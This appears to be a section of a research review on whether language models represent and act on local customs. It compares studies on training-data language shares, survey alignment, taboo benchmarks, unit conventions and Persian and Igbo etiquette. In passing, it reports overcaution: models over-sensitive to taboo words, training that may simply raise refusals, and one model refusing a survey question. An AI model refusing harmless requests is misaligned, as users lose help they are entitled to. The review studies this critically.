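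A large share of the training data does not guarantee that a model will represent the customs of a language's speakers. The text may contain little about customs, the speakers may describe their lives in another language, and the model may learn a custom in pretraining without using it in its answers.

### How unevenly languages share the web

Few developers publish the language mix of their training text, so researchers use the web as a stand-in. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills, lists each language's share of the pages in a 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and a common source of training text.

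| Language | Share of pages (%) | Speakers, including second-language speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | over 1,500 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 |
| Czech | 1.15 | 10 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 80 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003 | 13 |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's share of the training data. Czech has nearly twice as many pages as Arabic, though it has a small fraction of the speakers. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to the Philippine web being mostly in English. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about Filipino customs without much Tagalog text.

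The figures also depend on what one counts. Chinese makes up about 5% of pages in this snapshot but 1.2% of websites in a 2024 count. Language-identification software probably also misses some text in languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

A language's share of the training data clearly matters for how well a model handles that language. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and the quality of the results had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%. The disadvantage of small languages has been shrinking in newer models. But a model can translate Indonesian well without being able to predict what Indonesians do with presents.

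### A correlation across 21 languages

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, tested whether a language's share of the web is linked to how closely a model's survey answers match a country's. They used two OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed, 94 questions about political, social and ethical values from the World Values Survey, and 21 country-language pairs, such as Ethiopia and Amharic. They asked each question in the local language, told the model to answer as a citizen of the country, and averaged three replies. They counted the result as an error if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average.

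Error rates were higher for languages with a smaller share of the world's websites. The logarithm of this share explained 72% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for the newer GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the smallest shares as for those with the largest.

These percentages are imprecise because they rest on 21 data points. A standard 95% interval around the 44% figure runs from about 11% to 72%. The drop from 72% to 44% came partly because GPT-4o did better than its predecessor on languages with small shares, and partly because it made more errors on some with large shares, particularly on American answers in English.

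The rule for counting errors creates another problem, because a miss of the same size can count as an error in one country but not in another. Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. If a country's average is 2, a model that answers 3 makes an error. If the average is 8, only an answer of 4 or lower is an error, since even 10 is just 25% above the average.

This rule could inflate the link between language share and error rate. The survey's ethical questions mostly ask how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), so countries that strongly disapprove have low averages, and the rule counts even small misses for those countries as errors. Languages with small shares had clearly higher error rates on only three of the eleven topics: ethical values, security and political systems.

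Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is arbitrary and show results for other thresholds. At 10%, nearly all languages had high error rates and the link with web share was weaker. The link was strongest at around 60%, so the published figures, which use 50%, come from near the most favourable threshold.

The correlation also depends on which languages are included. The researchers left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate for its share of the web, and including it would probably have weakened the correlation. Removing English, Spanish and Portuguese, which are spoken in many countries, also weakened it. Hindi and Swahili did better than their shares would predict, and the researchers suggest this is because English is widespread in India and Kenya.

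Wealth is the most obvious alternative explanation. All eight languages that the study classes as low-resource, including Burmese, Hausa and Tajik, are from relatively poor countries, and the analysis relates errors only to a language's share of the web. There is some evidence that wealth, or something correlated with it, matters separately. In the simulation of 70,000 people's economic preferences, accuracy rose with a country's income but hardly depended on its number of internet users.

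A sample that included rich countries with small languages would help separate the two explanations. Icelandic, for example, has a smaller share of Common Crawl than Nepali (0.038% against 0.053%). If share is the cause, models should represent Icelanders' values less accurately than Nepalis', at least when other sources of information are equal.

Censorship is another possible confound. GPT-4o's answers differed most from the survey in countries including Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, and Kazemi and colleagues note that three of these four score poorly on internet freedom. People there may tell an interviewer things they would not post online. If so, training a model on more text from the same websites might not bring it closer to their private views, because that text reflects what people can safely publish.

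### What extra Arabic and Japanese text changes

Comparing models with different training mixes avoids some of these problems, because the countries stay the same. AlKhamissi and colleagues simulated Egyptian and American survey respondents. They expected models with more Arabic in their training to match Egyptians better, and they expected prompts in Arabic to help. The table gives the soft score, which includes partial credit, followed by the hard score, which counts only exact matches, both as percentages.

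| Model | Main training text | Egypt, English prompt | Egypt, Arabic prompt | US, English prompt | US, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly English | 47.1 / 23.4 | 50.2 / 28.6 | 66.0 / 40.2 | 63.8 / 38.4 |
| LLaMA-2 | Mostly English | 48.0 / 25.6 | 44.7 / 23.3 | 63.9 / 37.4 | 62.3 / 36.0 |
| AceGPT | LLaMA-2, then Arabic and English | 46.2 / 28.8 | 49.5 / 30.6 | 54.6 / 29.9 | 51.1 / 25.5 |
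| mT0 | Many languages | 45.2 / 28.8 | 46.7 / 27.1 | 53.2 / 28.3 | 57.8 / 34.5 |

The most informative comparison is between LLaMA-2 and AceGPT, which is LLaMA-2 with further training. With Arabic prompts, AceGPT matched Egyptians better than LLaMA-2 did on both the hard and soft scores. With English prompts, it did better on the hard score and slightly worse on the soft one.

The extra training also made the model a worse match for Americans. Averaged over both prompt languages, the gap between the American and Egyptian soft scores shrank from 16.8 points to 5.0, with 10.3 points of the drop coming from a worse match with Americans and only 1.5 from a better match with Egyptians. On the hard score, AceGPT matched Egyptians slightly better than it matched Americans (29.7% against 27.7%), although AlKhamissi and colleagues describe all four models as closer to Americans.

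The results for mT0 fit the hypothesis less well. Despite its more balanced training, it had the lowest average soft score for Egypt of the three models of equal size. Its hard score, however, was higher than LLaMA-2's. It also matched Americans better in Arabic than in English. When the researchers included the answers on which an Egyptian and the matching American agreed, mT0 matched each country better in the other country's language.

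Four models are too few to settle the question, especially since GPT-3.5 is much larger than the rest and the exact amount of Arabic in each model's training data is unknown. The prompts were also in Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians don't use in daily conversation. The map of values can't serve as a second test because AceGPT refused to answer one of the questions it is based on.

The evidence from Japanese is more favourable. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) assembled questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had GPT-4o grade models' free-form answers from 1 to 10 against people's answers. The models tested included the Swallow models, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral trained further on Japanese text.

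| Model | Original, all Japanese questions | Swallow version, all Japanese questions | Original, social norms | Swallow version, social norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 5.69 | 2.47 | 5.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 6.51 | 5.67 | 6.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 3.41 | 2.40 | 4.07 |

All three models improved, both overall and on social norms. The Swallow version of the small Llama model did almost as well as an original Llama model with nearly nine times as many weights (5.82). These results are the best evidence that adding text in a language helps a model represent that language's speakers, because each comparison is between versions of the same starting model. But some of the gain may come from the Japanese instructions that were also part of the further training, and a model that writes better Japanese may get higher grades for the same knowledge.

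### Does fluency bring cultural alignment?

If a model learned about a society simply by becoming better at its language, its knowledge of the society and its language ability should improve together. *Multilingual != Multicultural* tested this on three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The prompts, which named no country, asked the model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, such as abortion, and to write down the replies. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in real surveys. They measured language ability with standard tests in each language.

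Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched the survey better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true in English, but in Dutch those with better language skills matched the survey less well, and in Danish and Portuguese any link was too weak to detect. One possible reason is that language skills improve the match only up to a point, which the OpenAI models may have passed. This is still a guess, because each family had only three models.

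A model's consistency predicted its alignment better than its language ability did. Models that gave similar answers when asked about the same topic repeatedly tended to match the surveys better. The highest alignment scores were only about 0.4, where 1 would mean the model ranked topics by public support exactly as people do.

The study also compared answers in each language with local and American opinion. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Dutch has several times as many speakers as Danish and more text online, so if a larger share of the training data brought answers closer to local opinion, fewer models should have been closer to American opinion in Dutch than in Danish. The study measured how well models handle a language, not how much of it they had learned from, so these results don't show that language share is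 irrelevant. They do show that a model's fluency in Danish or Dutch is weak evidence that its answers reflect Danish or Dutch opinion.

The kind of text may matter as much as the amount, but researchers have not found a simple rule for which kind helps. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 9 to 13 post-training data sets for each of three languages, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. They measured features of each data set, such as how varied its vocabulary was, how repetitive it was and how similar its examples were in meaning, and combined these into three dimensions for each language. They trained three language models separately on every data set and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

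Arabic data sets that scored higher on the first dimension, which mostly reflects similarity of meaning, tended to give LLaMA better results on one knowledge test (a correlation of 0.85). But on a Japanese test, the corresponding dimension had a correlation of −0.68 with Mistral's results. No dimension predicted performance across languages, models and tests. With so few data sets and so many combinations, some strong correlations would appear by chance.

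Masoud and colleagues then trained models on selected examples from the high or low end of each dimension and compared them with models trained on random examples. For the third Arabic dimension, models trained on high-end examples did better than those trained on random examples in nine of 15 comparisons and worse in two. Models trained on low-end examples did better in eight and worse in three. Since both extremes seem to help, it is hard to see how a developer could use this dimension.

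### Tracing answers back to documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, looked for the documents a model learned from, which correlations between language share and scores cannot identify. They used OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public and searchable, and had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would wear or eat for dinner. They collected 300 completions per culture for each topic.

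For every food or garment in the completions, the researchers searched for documents that mention it near a culture's name and in which that culture is prominent. For each culture, they calculated the fraction of all documents about the item that met these criteria. If the fraction was far higher for one culture than for the others, they classified the item as memorised for that culture. Biryani qualified for India, while roast turkey didn't qualify for any culture in their example.

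Cultures named in more documents had more memorised items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Part of this correlation probably comes from the method, since a culture that appears in many documents will also appear near more foods. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had a memorised garment.

Memorised items also made up little of what the model wrote. Generic items such as chicken, rice and jeans were 79% of food answers and 91% of clothing answers, while memorised items were about 4% and under 1%. The memorised share of food answers varied widely, with 42% for Mexico and none for Trinidad. For cultures with little coverage in the training data, the model also tended to name other cultures' foods. In clothing, it described some South Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos, a garment it had memorised for Japan.

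These results support the idea that coverage matters, but coverage here means how often documents in any language name a culture. OLMo-7B's pretraining text is overwhelmingly English, but the five cultures with the most memorised foods were those of Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria. The model had therefore learned about their dishes mainly from English documents.

Nigeria shows why a model can represent a country's food accurately but not its people's values. Kazemi and colleagues asked questions in Hausa, the language of about 0.0001% of the world's websites, and found some of their largest errors for Nigeria. A model can learn what Nigerians eat from English recipes and restaurant reviews, but these contain little about what Hausa speakers think of divorce or democracy. The two studies used different models, so the contrast between food and values is only suggestive.

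### One language, many countries

Using language share as a measure assumes that all text in a language is evidence about the same people, which is clearly wrong for languages such as Arabic and Spanish. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million texts, mostly from public training sets, by their cultural content and the places they describe. The table shows the places that appear most often in cultural texts from CulturaX, a large collection of web pages for pretraining.

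| Language of the text | Most common place | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopia (73%) | Turkey (3%) | Eritrea (2%) |
| Arabic | Egypt (19%) | Saudi Arabia (11%) | Morocco (6%) |
| English | United States (18%) | India (8%) | United Kingdom (4%) |
| German | Germany (63%) | Austria (9%) | Switzerland (6%) |
| Portuguese | Brazil (74%) | Portugal (11%) | United States (1%) |
| Spanish | Spain (32%) | Mexico (13%) | Argentina (13%) |

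Spanish text describes Spain more than twice as often as Mexico, even though Mexico has more than twice as many people. Algeria isn't among the top five places in Arabic text, so it gets less than 5% of the cultural text in Arabic, which makes up 0.65% of web pages. This may be one reason models could not reproduce the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic.

Ethnic groups within a country can also share a national language, so the language of a text doesn't always identify the group it describes. Only about 43 million of the roughly 200 million people who speak Indonesian have it as their first language, and many of the rest grew up with a regional language such as Javanese. A page in Indonesian about opening presents may describe a Javanese, Batak or Balinese family.

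Adding languages to a training set broadens its coverage. Sahu and colleagues found that the number of places described kept growing as they added languages to their samples, but the proportion of text with cultural content soon stopped growing. That proportion depended more on how the developers had obtained the text. In the Aya Dataset, for which volunteers around the world wrote prompts in their own languages, 68% of the prompts had cultural content.

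### Customs that locals rarely write down

People seldom explain what everyone around them already knows. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which CARE questions they could answer immediately, without looking anything up. They also searched Google for each question, had GPT-4o grade the text of the top ten pages, and kept the best score. The table gives the results for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, in that order.

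| Topic | Questions that locals could answer at once | Best web page, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96%, 100%, 87% | 2.7, 2.3, 2.6 |
| Everyday knowledge | 100%, 90%, 93% | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 |
| Named things, such as dishes or places | 50%, 70%, 17% | 5.6, 5.9, 3.4 |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56%, 20%, 23% | 6.5, 7.2, 3.0 |

For Chinese and Arab culture, the web was least helpful on the topics that locals knew best. The contrast is weaker for Japanese culture because Japanese pages scored low on every topic.

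The researchers then compared searches in the local language with searches in English. Local-language pages were better for named things, opinions and proverbs, while English pages were better for social norms and everyday knowledge. One question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the trailers or the film starts. Someone who grew up in China has little reason to write about this, but a foreign student may ask about it online and get an answer in English.

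The way Guo and colleagues collected their questions may have exaggerated this result. To find norms and everyday knowledge, they asked native speakers who had lived abroad to look for online posts about culture shock. These posts describe customs that foreigners notice, which are the ones people are most likely to have explained in English. A custom that no visitor has remarked on may be missing from both the English and the local-language web.

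Models generally answered better in the local language than in English, although the advantage was smaller for everyday knowledge. Prompting in Chinese may therefore help even when the clearest explanation of a custom is written in English.

In the example of the Indonesian present, more Indonesian text might therefore help less than one would expect. Indonesians may write about hundreds of birthday parties without ever stating that the host sets the presents aside, because their readers would take it for granted. The Cultural Atlas states it in one line, in English, for outsiders. A model that learns only from explicit statements like this could state the rule but would have little basis for predicting when Indonesians ignore it.

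### Cultural content after pretraining

A language's share usually refers to the pretraining data, but models also learn from later data that teach them how to respond. Sahu and colleagues compared the proportion of texts with cultural content in widely used data sets for each stage.

| Stage | Data set | Texts with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
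| Training on preferences | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Training on reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

They call this decline a culture funnel, although the proportion is a little higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. For comparison, about 24% of the prompts in a collection of real conversations with AI systems had cultural content, twice the proportion in the instruction data.

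Much of the decline comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics made up about 42% of the instruction sample and 89% of the reasoning sample, and few maths problems involve customs. But the proportion also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it dropped from 88% in the pretraining data to 49% in the instruction data and 26% in the reasoning data.

Several choices in the study probably make the decline look steeper than it is. The labels cover whole documents in pretraining but only the prompts in later stages, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival or a dish than a one-line request. The sample also has equal numbers of documents from most languages other than English, so 65% is not the proportion in the collection as developers would normally use it. People also disagreed about what counts as cultural, with agreement ranging from 0.24 to 0.57 across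 languages, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In traditional Chinese, the labelling model's agreement with the majority of people was only 0.11.

At every stage, most of the cultural content was facts or general references to things like food, holidays and famous names. Far less of it was about how people treat each other or what they prefer. This could help explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on questions about what to do in everyday situations, such as at someone's party.

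A model doesn't necessarily lose what it learned earlier when only a small proportion of its post-training data is cultural. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of its earlier knowledge later training overwrites. Post-training can also teach a model to favour some places over others, as the increase in mentions of Japan after instruction tuning suggests.

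Guo and colleagues' results don't consistently support their claim that post-training works best when a model already has the knowledge. Mistral 7B, which started with little knowledge of Chinese dishes, places and proverbs, did no better on them after training on native speakers' preferences between answers. But Llama 3.1 8B also started with a low score on Chinese culture, and it rose from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10, while the much stronger Qwen2.5 7B rose only from 7.28 to 7.61.

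Sahu and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether changing the post-training data would help. In the first, they further trained Tiny Aya Global, a small finished model, on only the cultural part of an instruction data set, about 15% of the whole. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on NormAd, the test of etiquette, but fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, the test of everyday facts, and by 5 points on mathematics.

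The second experiment kept all the data and added culture markers to the prompts and replies. These are labels that give a text's cultural category, subject, task, place and language. Many were removed at random so that the model would not depend on them. The model trained with labels scored 73.4% on NormAd, compared with 65.4% for a model trained on the same data without them. It also scored higher on BBQ, the test of bias (47.3% compared with 41.3%), but slightly lower on BLEnD (29% compared with 30%).

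Labels add no new facts about what people eat or celebrate, so the lack of improvement on BLEnD is unsurprising. The gain on NormAd suggests that the unlabelled model had information about norms that it didn't use well, although the subject and task labels may have contributed along with the cultural ones. The data set also shows that a language's share of the text can reveal little about the text's cultural content. Sahu and colleagues made it by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave all 67 languages a similar share but added no customs that were missing from the English original.

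## Does a model that knows a local custom act on it?

The knowledge-action gap is the difference between how often a model recognises a custom and how often its own answers or advice follow it. To measure it, researchers have to test the same custom twice, once as a question of fact and once in a situation that doesn't mention the custom. In the Indonesian example, the first question could be whether hosts in Indonesia usually wait before opening a gift. The second could come from someone in Jakarta who has just received a wrapped present from a guest and asks what to do next.

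The average rates at which a model recognises and follows customs aren't enough to work out how often it ignores customs it knows. Suppose a model recognises 70 of 100 customs and follows 40. If it recognises all 40 that it follows, it ignores 30 customs it knows. But if the 40 include the 30 customs it doesn't recognise, it follows only 10 of those it knows and ignores 60. The second case is possible because a model can act correctly without knowing the custom. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a model that used general business ethics to correctly judge a behaviour inappropriate, without referring to the local norm.

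### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, CulShield, covers about 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. They collected the taboos from websites, including travel blogs and the Cultural Atlas, and kept those that came from an authoritative source or appeared at least twice. Three experts then checked the list.

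One of the taboos is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, because saying in Chinese that a man "wears a green hat" means his partner is unfaithful. The table shows the three kinds of question in CulShield and the number of each in its three languages (English, Chinese and Spanish).

| Kind of question | Number | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6,889 | Can one give a Chinese man a green hat? | No |
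| Over-sensitivity | 4,547 | Can one give a Saudi Arabian a green hat? | Yes |
| Hidden taboo | 4,415 | A user wants help choosing a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend | Decline, explain why and suggest another gift |

(The last example comes from a training set that the researchers built in the same way as the test.)

GPT-4o judged whether each reply to a hidden-taboo question violated the taboo. These are the English results for five of the twelve models.

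| Model | Direct questions correct | Over-sensitive answers | Hidden taboos violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 11% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 20% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76% | 13% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 29% | 82% |
| PolyLM-13B | 45% | 42% | 92% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least over-sensitive model but had the second-highest violation rate. If the direct and hidden questions cover the taboos evenly, Gemini must have both recognised and violated at least 58% of the taboos, because the two rates, 71% and 87%, add up to 158%.

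### Does knowing a taboo make a difference?

For two models, He and colleagues compared knowledge and behaviour taboo by taboo. These are the results in English.

| | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the taboo and respected it | 27.2% | 28.9% |
| Recognised the taboo but violated it | 68.2% | 63.2% |
| Didn't recognise the taboo and violated it | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Didn't recognise the taboo but respected it | 1.2% | 3.0% |

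The second row shows the knowledge-action gap most clearly. More surprisingly, the table also implies that recognising a taboo hardly affected behaviour. GPT-4o mini violated 71% of the taboos it recognised and 73% of those it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 69% and 62%.

This may be partly because the test for recognition was too easy. GPT-4o mini answered 76% of the direct questions correctly, but is listed in the table as recognising over 95% of the taboos. There are about 3.4 direct questions per taboo, so a taboo may have counted as recognised even when the model got some of them wrong. If one correct answer was enough, a model that guessed at random would "recognise" about nine in ten taboos. *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural facts, similarly warns that a model asked the same question repeatedly sometimes answers correctly by chance, without stable knowledge.

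Several models also violated fewer taboos when the culture was more distant from the one associated with the language of the question. For GPT-4o mini in English, the correlation between cultural distance and violations was −0.47. He et al. suggest that language affects how cautious a model is. Another possibility is that taboos from distant cultures, perhaps including rules about religious dress, are easier for a model trained mainly on English to recognize.

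### Training models to notice taboos

He and colleagues also tried to close the gap between knowing a custom and acting on it by training models on 658 new hidden-taboo questions. GPT-4o wrote the answers, each of which declines the request, gives a reason and suggests an alternative. For the green hat, the model learns to decline, explain what the hat implies and propose another colour or a different gift.

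This training cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 67.5% to 22.0%, but its accuracy on direct questions fell from 75.6% to 69.0%. The researchers attribute the fall to over-sensitivity, in which the model reacted to sensitive words and ignored the cultural context. They then added 2,432 questions and answers based on the World Values Survey, along with 24 direct questions about taboos. With this mixture, accuracy rose to 78.1% and violations were 23.3%. The training was less effective in Spanish, where violations fell from 65.0% to 39.5%.

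The taboo-by-taboo results also improved. The share of taboos that the models recognised but violated in English fell from 63% to 22% for Qwen3-8B and from 63% to 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had excluded training questions that closely resembled the test, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement.

A few hundred examples can't teach a model 2,020 taboos, which suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge before training. But the models may also have simply learned to refuse more often, since the judge counts any explicit refusal as safe. The over-sensitivity questions don't rule this out because they require only a yes or no answer. A trained model could correctly say that a green hat is fine for a Saudi Arabian and still refuse to help someone choose one.

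### Knowing where a user is from

The gap between knowing a convention and acting on it also appears with conventions that hardly anyone would object to. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models answer in the units used in the user's country. Their data set, CAPRI, has 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price, with users from ten countries. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, then shows the model a picture and asks for the temperature. The model should answer in Celsius, or give the same temperature in Fahrenheit if the user is American.

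In a separate test, the researchers asked the models where the user was from. The models identified the country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. They chose the right units 30% to 60% of the time without any clues, and this improved much more slowly as clues were added. When the user named the country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, which seemed unable to connect countries with their units.

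The models did much better when told to work out the user's background before answering, and the best ones then chose the right units at least as often as they had identified the country. The instruction contains no facts about France or Fahrenheit, so the models must already have had the information. Smaller models still showed a gap, which suggests that some of them have trouble combining two facts even when told to. Since larger models did better, the results for small or older models may overstate the gap in the leading models of late 2026.

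The models' answers without any clues about the country support the same conclusion. When they guessed a country, they most often guessed the United States, but they usually gave measurements in metric units. The exception was price, which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always gave in dollars.

People usually meet CAPRI's standard of success, but not always. When people who had lived in the countries took the chatbot's role, they chose the expected units over 85% of the time. On control conversations with American users, they averaged over 75%.

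Units are also much simpler than manners, because a country has a standard unit for temperature, while hosts in the same country may disagree about when to open a present. Miao and colleagues also tested vaguer expressions, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". Stating the user's country changed only about 3% to 9% of the three models' answers. These questions have no correct answer, so it is unclear whether the answers should have changed more.

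### Accepting good manners but missing bad ones

Iranian etiquette is closer to the case of the Indonesian present. Under the custom of *taarof*, a guest refuses food twice and accepts it on the third offer. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, tested seven small models on such customs. The models averaged 76.7% on questions of fact, such as which fruit is a symbol on the table on Yalda night, and 55.4% on questions about situations. One of the latter asks why a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon. (In traditional Persian medicine, melon is a "cold" food that would prolong the illness.)

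Both kinds of question had four options, so guessing can't explain the difference. But the questions covered different material, and the ones about situations may have been harder. The result is weaker evidence of a gap between knowing a custom and acting on it than a test of the same customs in both forms would give.

The study's paired scenarios are more informative. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters a family gathering. In the first version, everyone younger stands up, and in the second, everyone greets her warmly from their seats. The model has to say whether the family followed Persian tradition. The table shows how often three of the models were right and the average for all seven.

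| Model | Accepted proper behaviour | Rejected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 31% |
| Dorna2 8B | 91% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 73% |
| Average of seven models | 78% | 40% |

The last row's two figures average 59%, not far above the 50% a model would get by always answering yes. So most of the models' success with proper behaviour comes from a tendency to approve. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian texts usually mention customs favourably, so a model learns to approve when it sees a familiar word such as *taarof*, whatever the people in the story do.

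Dorna2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Persian text. This training made it much more likely to accept proper behaviour but much less likely to identify violations. Its score on facts also fell from 80% to 73%. The Japanese Swallow models improved on social norms after similar training, so the effect may depend on how much the added text contains beyond cultural facts.

These scenarios are explicitly about Persian tradition, and the prompts described the model as an expert on Iranian culture. They test whether a model can apply a custom to a situation, which is a step towards acting on it, but not whether it would tell a user to stand up when an aunt comes in.

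### Recognising a custom without being able to explain it

Even a good score on factual questions can exaggerate what a model knows. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the customs of the Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria. One question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The models answered each question by choosing from four options. For a sample of 59 questions, they also explained the custom in two to four sentences, and a native speaker graded the explanations.

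GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97.2% and 26.0% on the same two measures. No other model gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. The prompt language wasn't the cause, since only 4% of explanations were correct even when the whole exchange was in English.

A model can recognise a custom without being able to explain it. This gap is separate from the one between knowledge and action, but it makes that one harder to measure, because studies often test knowledge with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. If a model picks the right meaning of a kola nut only because the other options sound wrong, it may fail to act on the custom because it doesn't know it.

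Models do translate culture-specific terms better when they know them. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), Yuan, Ye and colleagues had models translate sentences from novels containing such terms, for example *pipa*, a Chinese lute. They also gave the models a multiple-choice quiz on the right translation of each term. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-72B's translations averaged 5.11 for accuracy in context when it had answered the quiz correctly and 4.52 when it hadn't. The other models showed similar differences.

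But the model translated some sentences poorly even when it had picked the right term in the quiz. Having the model identify the cultural terms before translating the sentence narrowed this gap. As in CAPRI, a separate step for the cultural information helped the model apply its knowledge.

### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* tested whether models choose actions that fit the values they state. Its framework, ValueActionLens, covers 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 12 countries and 11 areas of life. For each combination, a model says whether it agrees with the value, then chooses between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. In one example about work in India, a model disagreed with social power but chose to make the team's decisions and enforce its deadlines.

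The paper's main score makes such conflicts look more common than they are. GPT-4o mini scored from 0.47 for the Philippines to 0.67 for the United States, where 1 is perfect, but its stated values and actions conflicted in only 15.5% of cases. The other models' rates were between 14% and 19%.

The reason is that the score, F1, ignores values that a model agrees with in both tasks. Suppose a model agrees with 75 of 100 values in both tasks, disagrees with 10 in both, and contradicts itself on 15. It is consistent on 85% of the values, but its F1 score is 2 × 10 ÷ (2 × 10 + 15), or 0.57. Models agreed with most values, so a few conflicts lowered their scores a lot.

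Some conflicts may also come from the test itself. A language model wrote the actions. People from relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 and found 88% correct. If an action doesn't express the value it was written to express, a consistent model could look inconsistent.

GPT-4o mini was generally more consistent for North America and Europe than for Asia and Africa, but Gemma 2 9B hardly showed this pattern. The framework compares a model's stated values only with its own choices, so a model could be perfectly consistent about Nigeria and still choose actions that most Nigerians would reject. The results show that a model's stated values are an imperfect guide to its choices, but they don't show whether it acts on customs it knows.

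### Could something else explain the gap?

Results like these have at least four other explanations. Guessing may inflate scores on knowledge questions, graders may judge actions too strictly, the test may lead models into mistakes, or users may not want the local custom applied. The table shows how well each study rules these out.

| Study | Guessing | Strict graders | Leading questions | Unwanted customs |
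|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (taboos) | Mostly ruled out | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Miao and colleagues (units) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Mostly ruled out |
| Sakhaeirad and colleagues (Persian customs) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Uzor and colleagues (Igbo customs) | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Yuan and colleagues (translation) | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |

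Most tests of cultural norms use fixed formats such as true-or-false statements or multiple choice (*Cultural Compass*, 2026), so a model can get some answers right by guessing. CulShield's over-sensitivity questions help check for this by asking about the same acts in countries where they are acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered no to 71% of the real taboos but to only 11% of the acceptable acts. If it also answers no to 11% of the taboos it doesn't know, it knows about 67% of them, and guessing adds little to its score. By the same calculation, PolyLM knows only about 6%, so most of its violations probably reflect ignorance.

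The wrong options in the Igbo test were probably easy to eliminate, since random guessing doesn't explain the results there either. A model that knew 83% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would score about 87%, as GPT-4o mini did, but it should be able to explain far more than 2.3% of the customs. Other formats make elimination harder. *MyCulture* (2025), a test about Malaysia, includes questions that require a model to supply every correct statement without seeing a list of options. The answer format also affects advice. Arif and colleagues found that models followed documented norms less often in free replies than when choosing between two options.

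CulShield's strict judge counts a reply as a violation if it helps with the request and adds only a mild warning, or if it avoids the taboo without pointing it out. A model that answered the request for a green hat by recommending a navy one could therefore fail, even though the navy hat would be a good present for the friend. The judge agreed well with human annotators (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the annotators were following similar rules.

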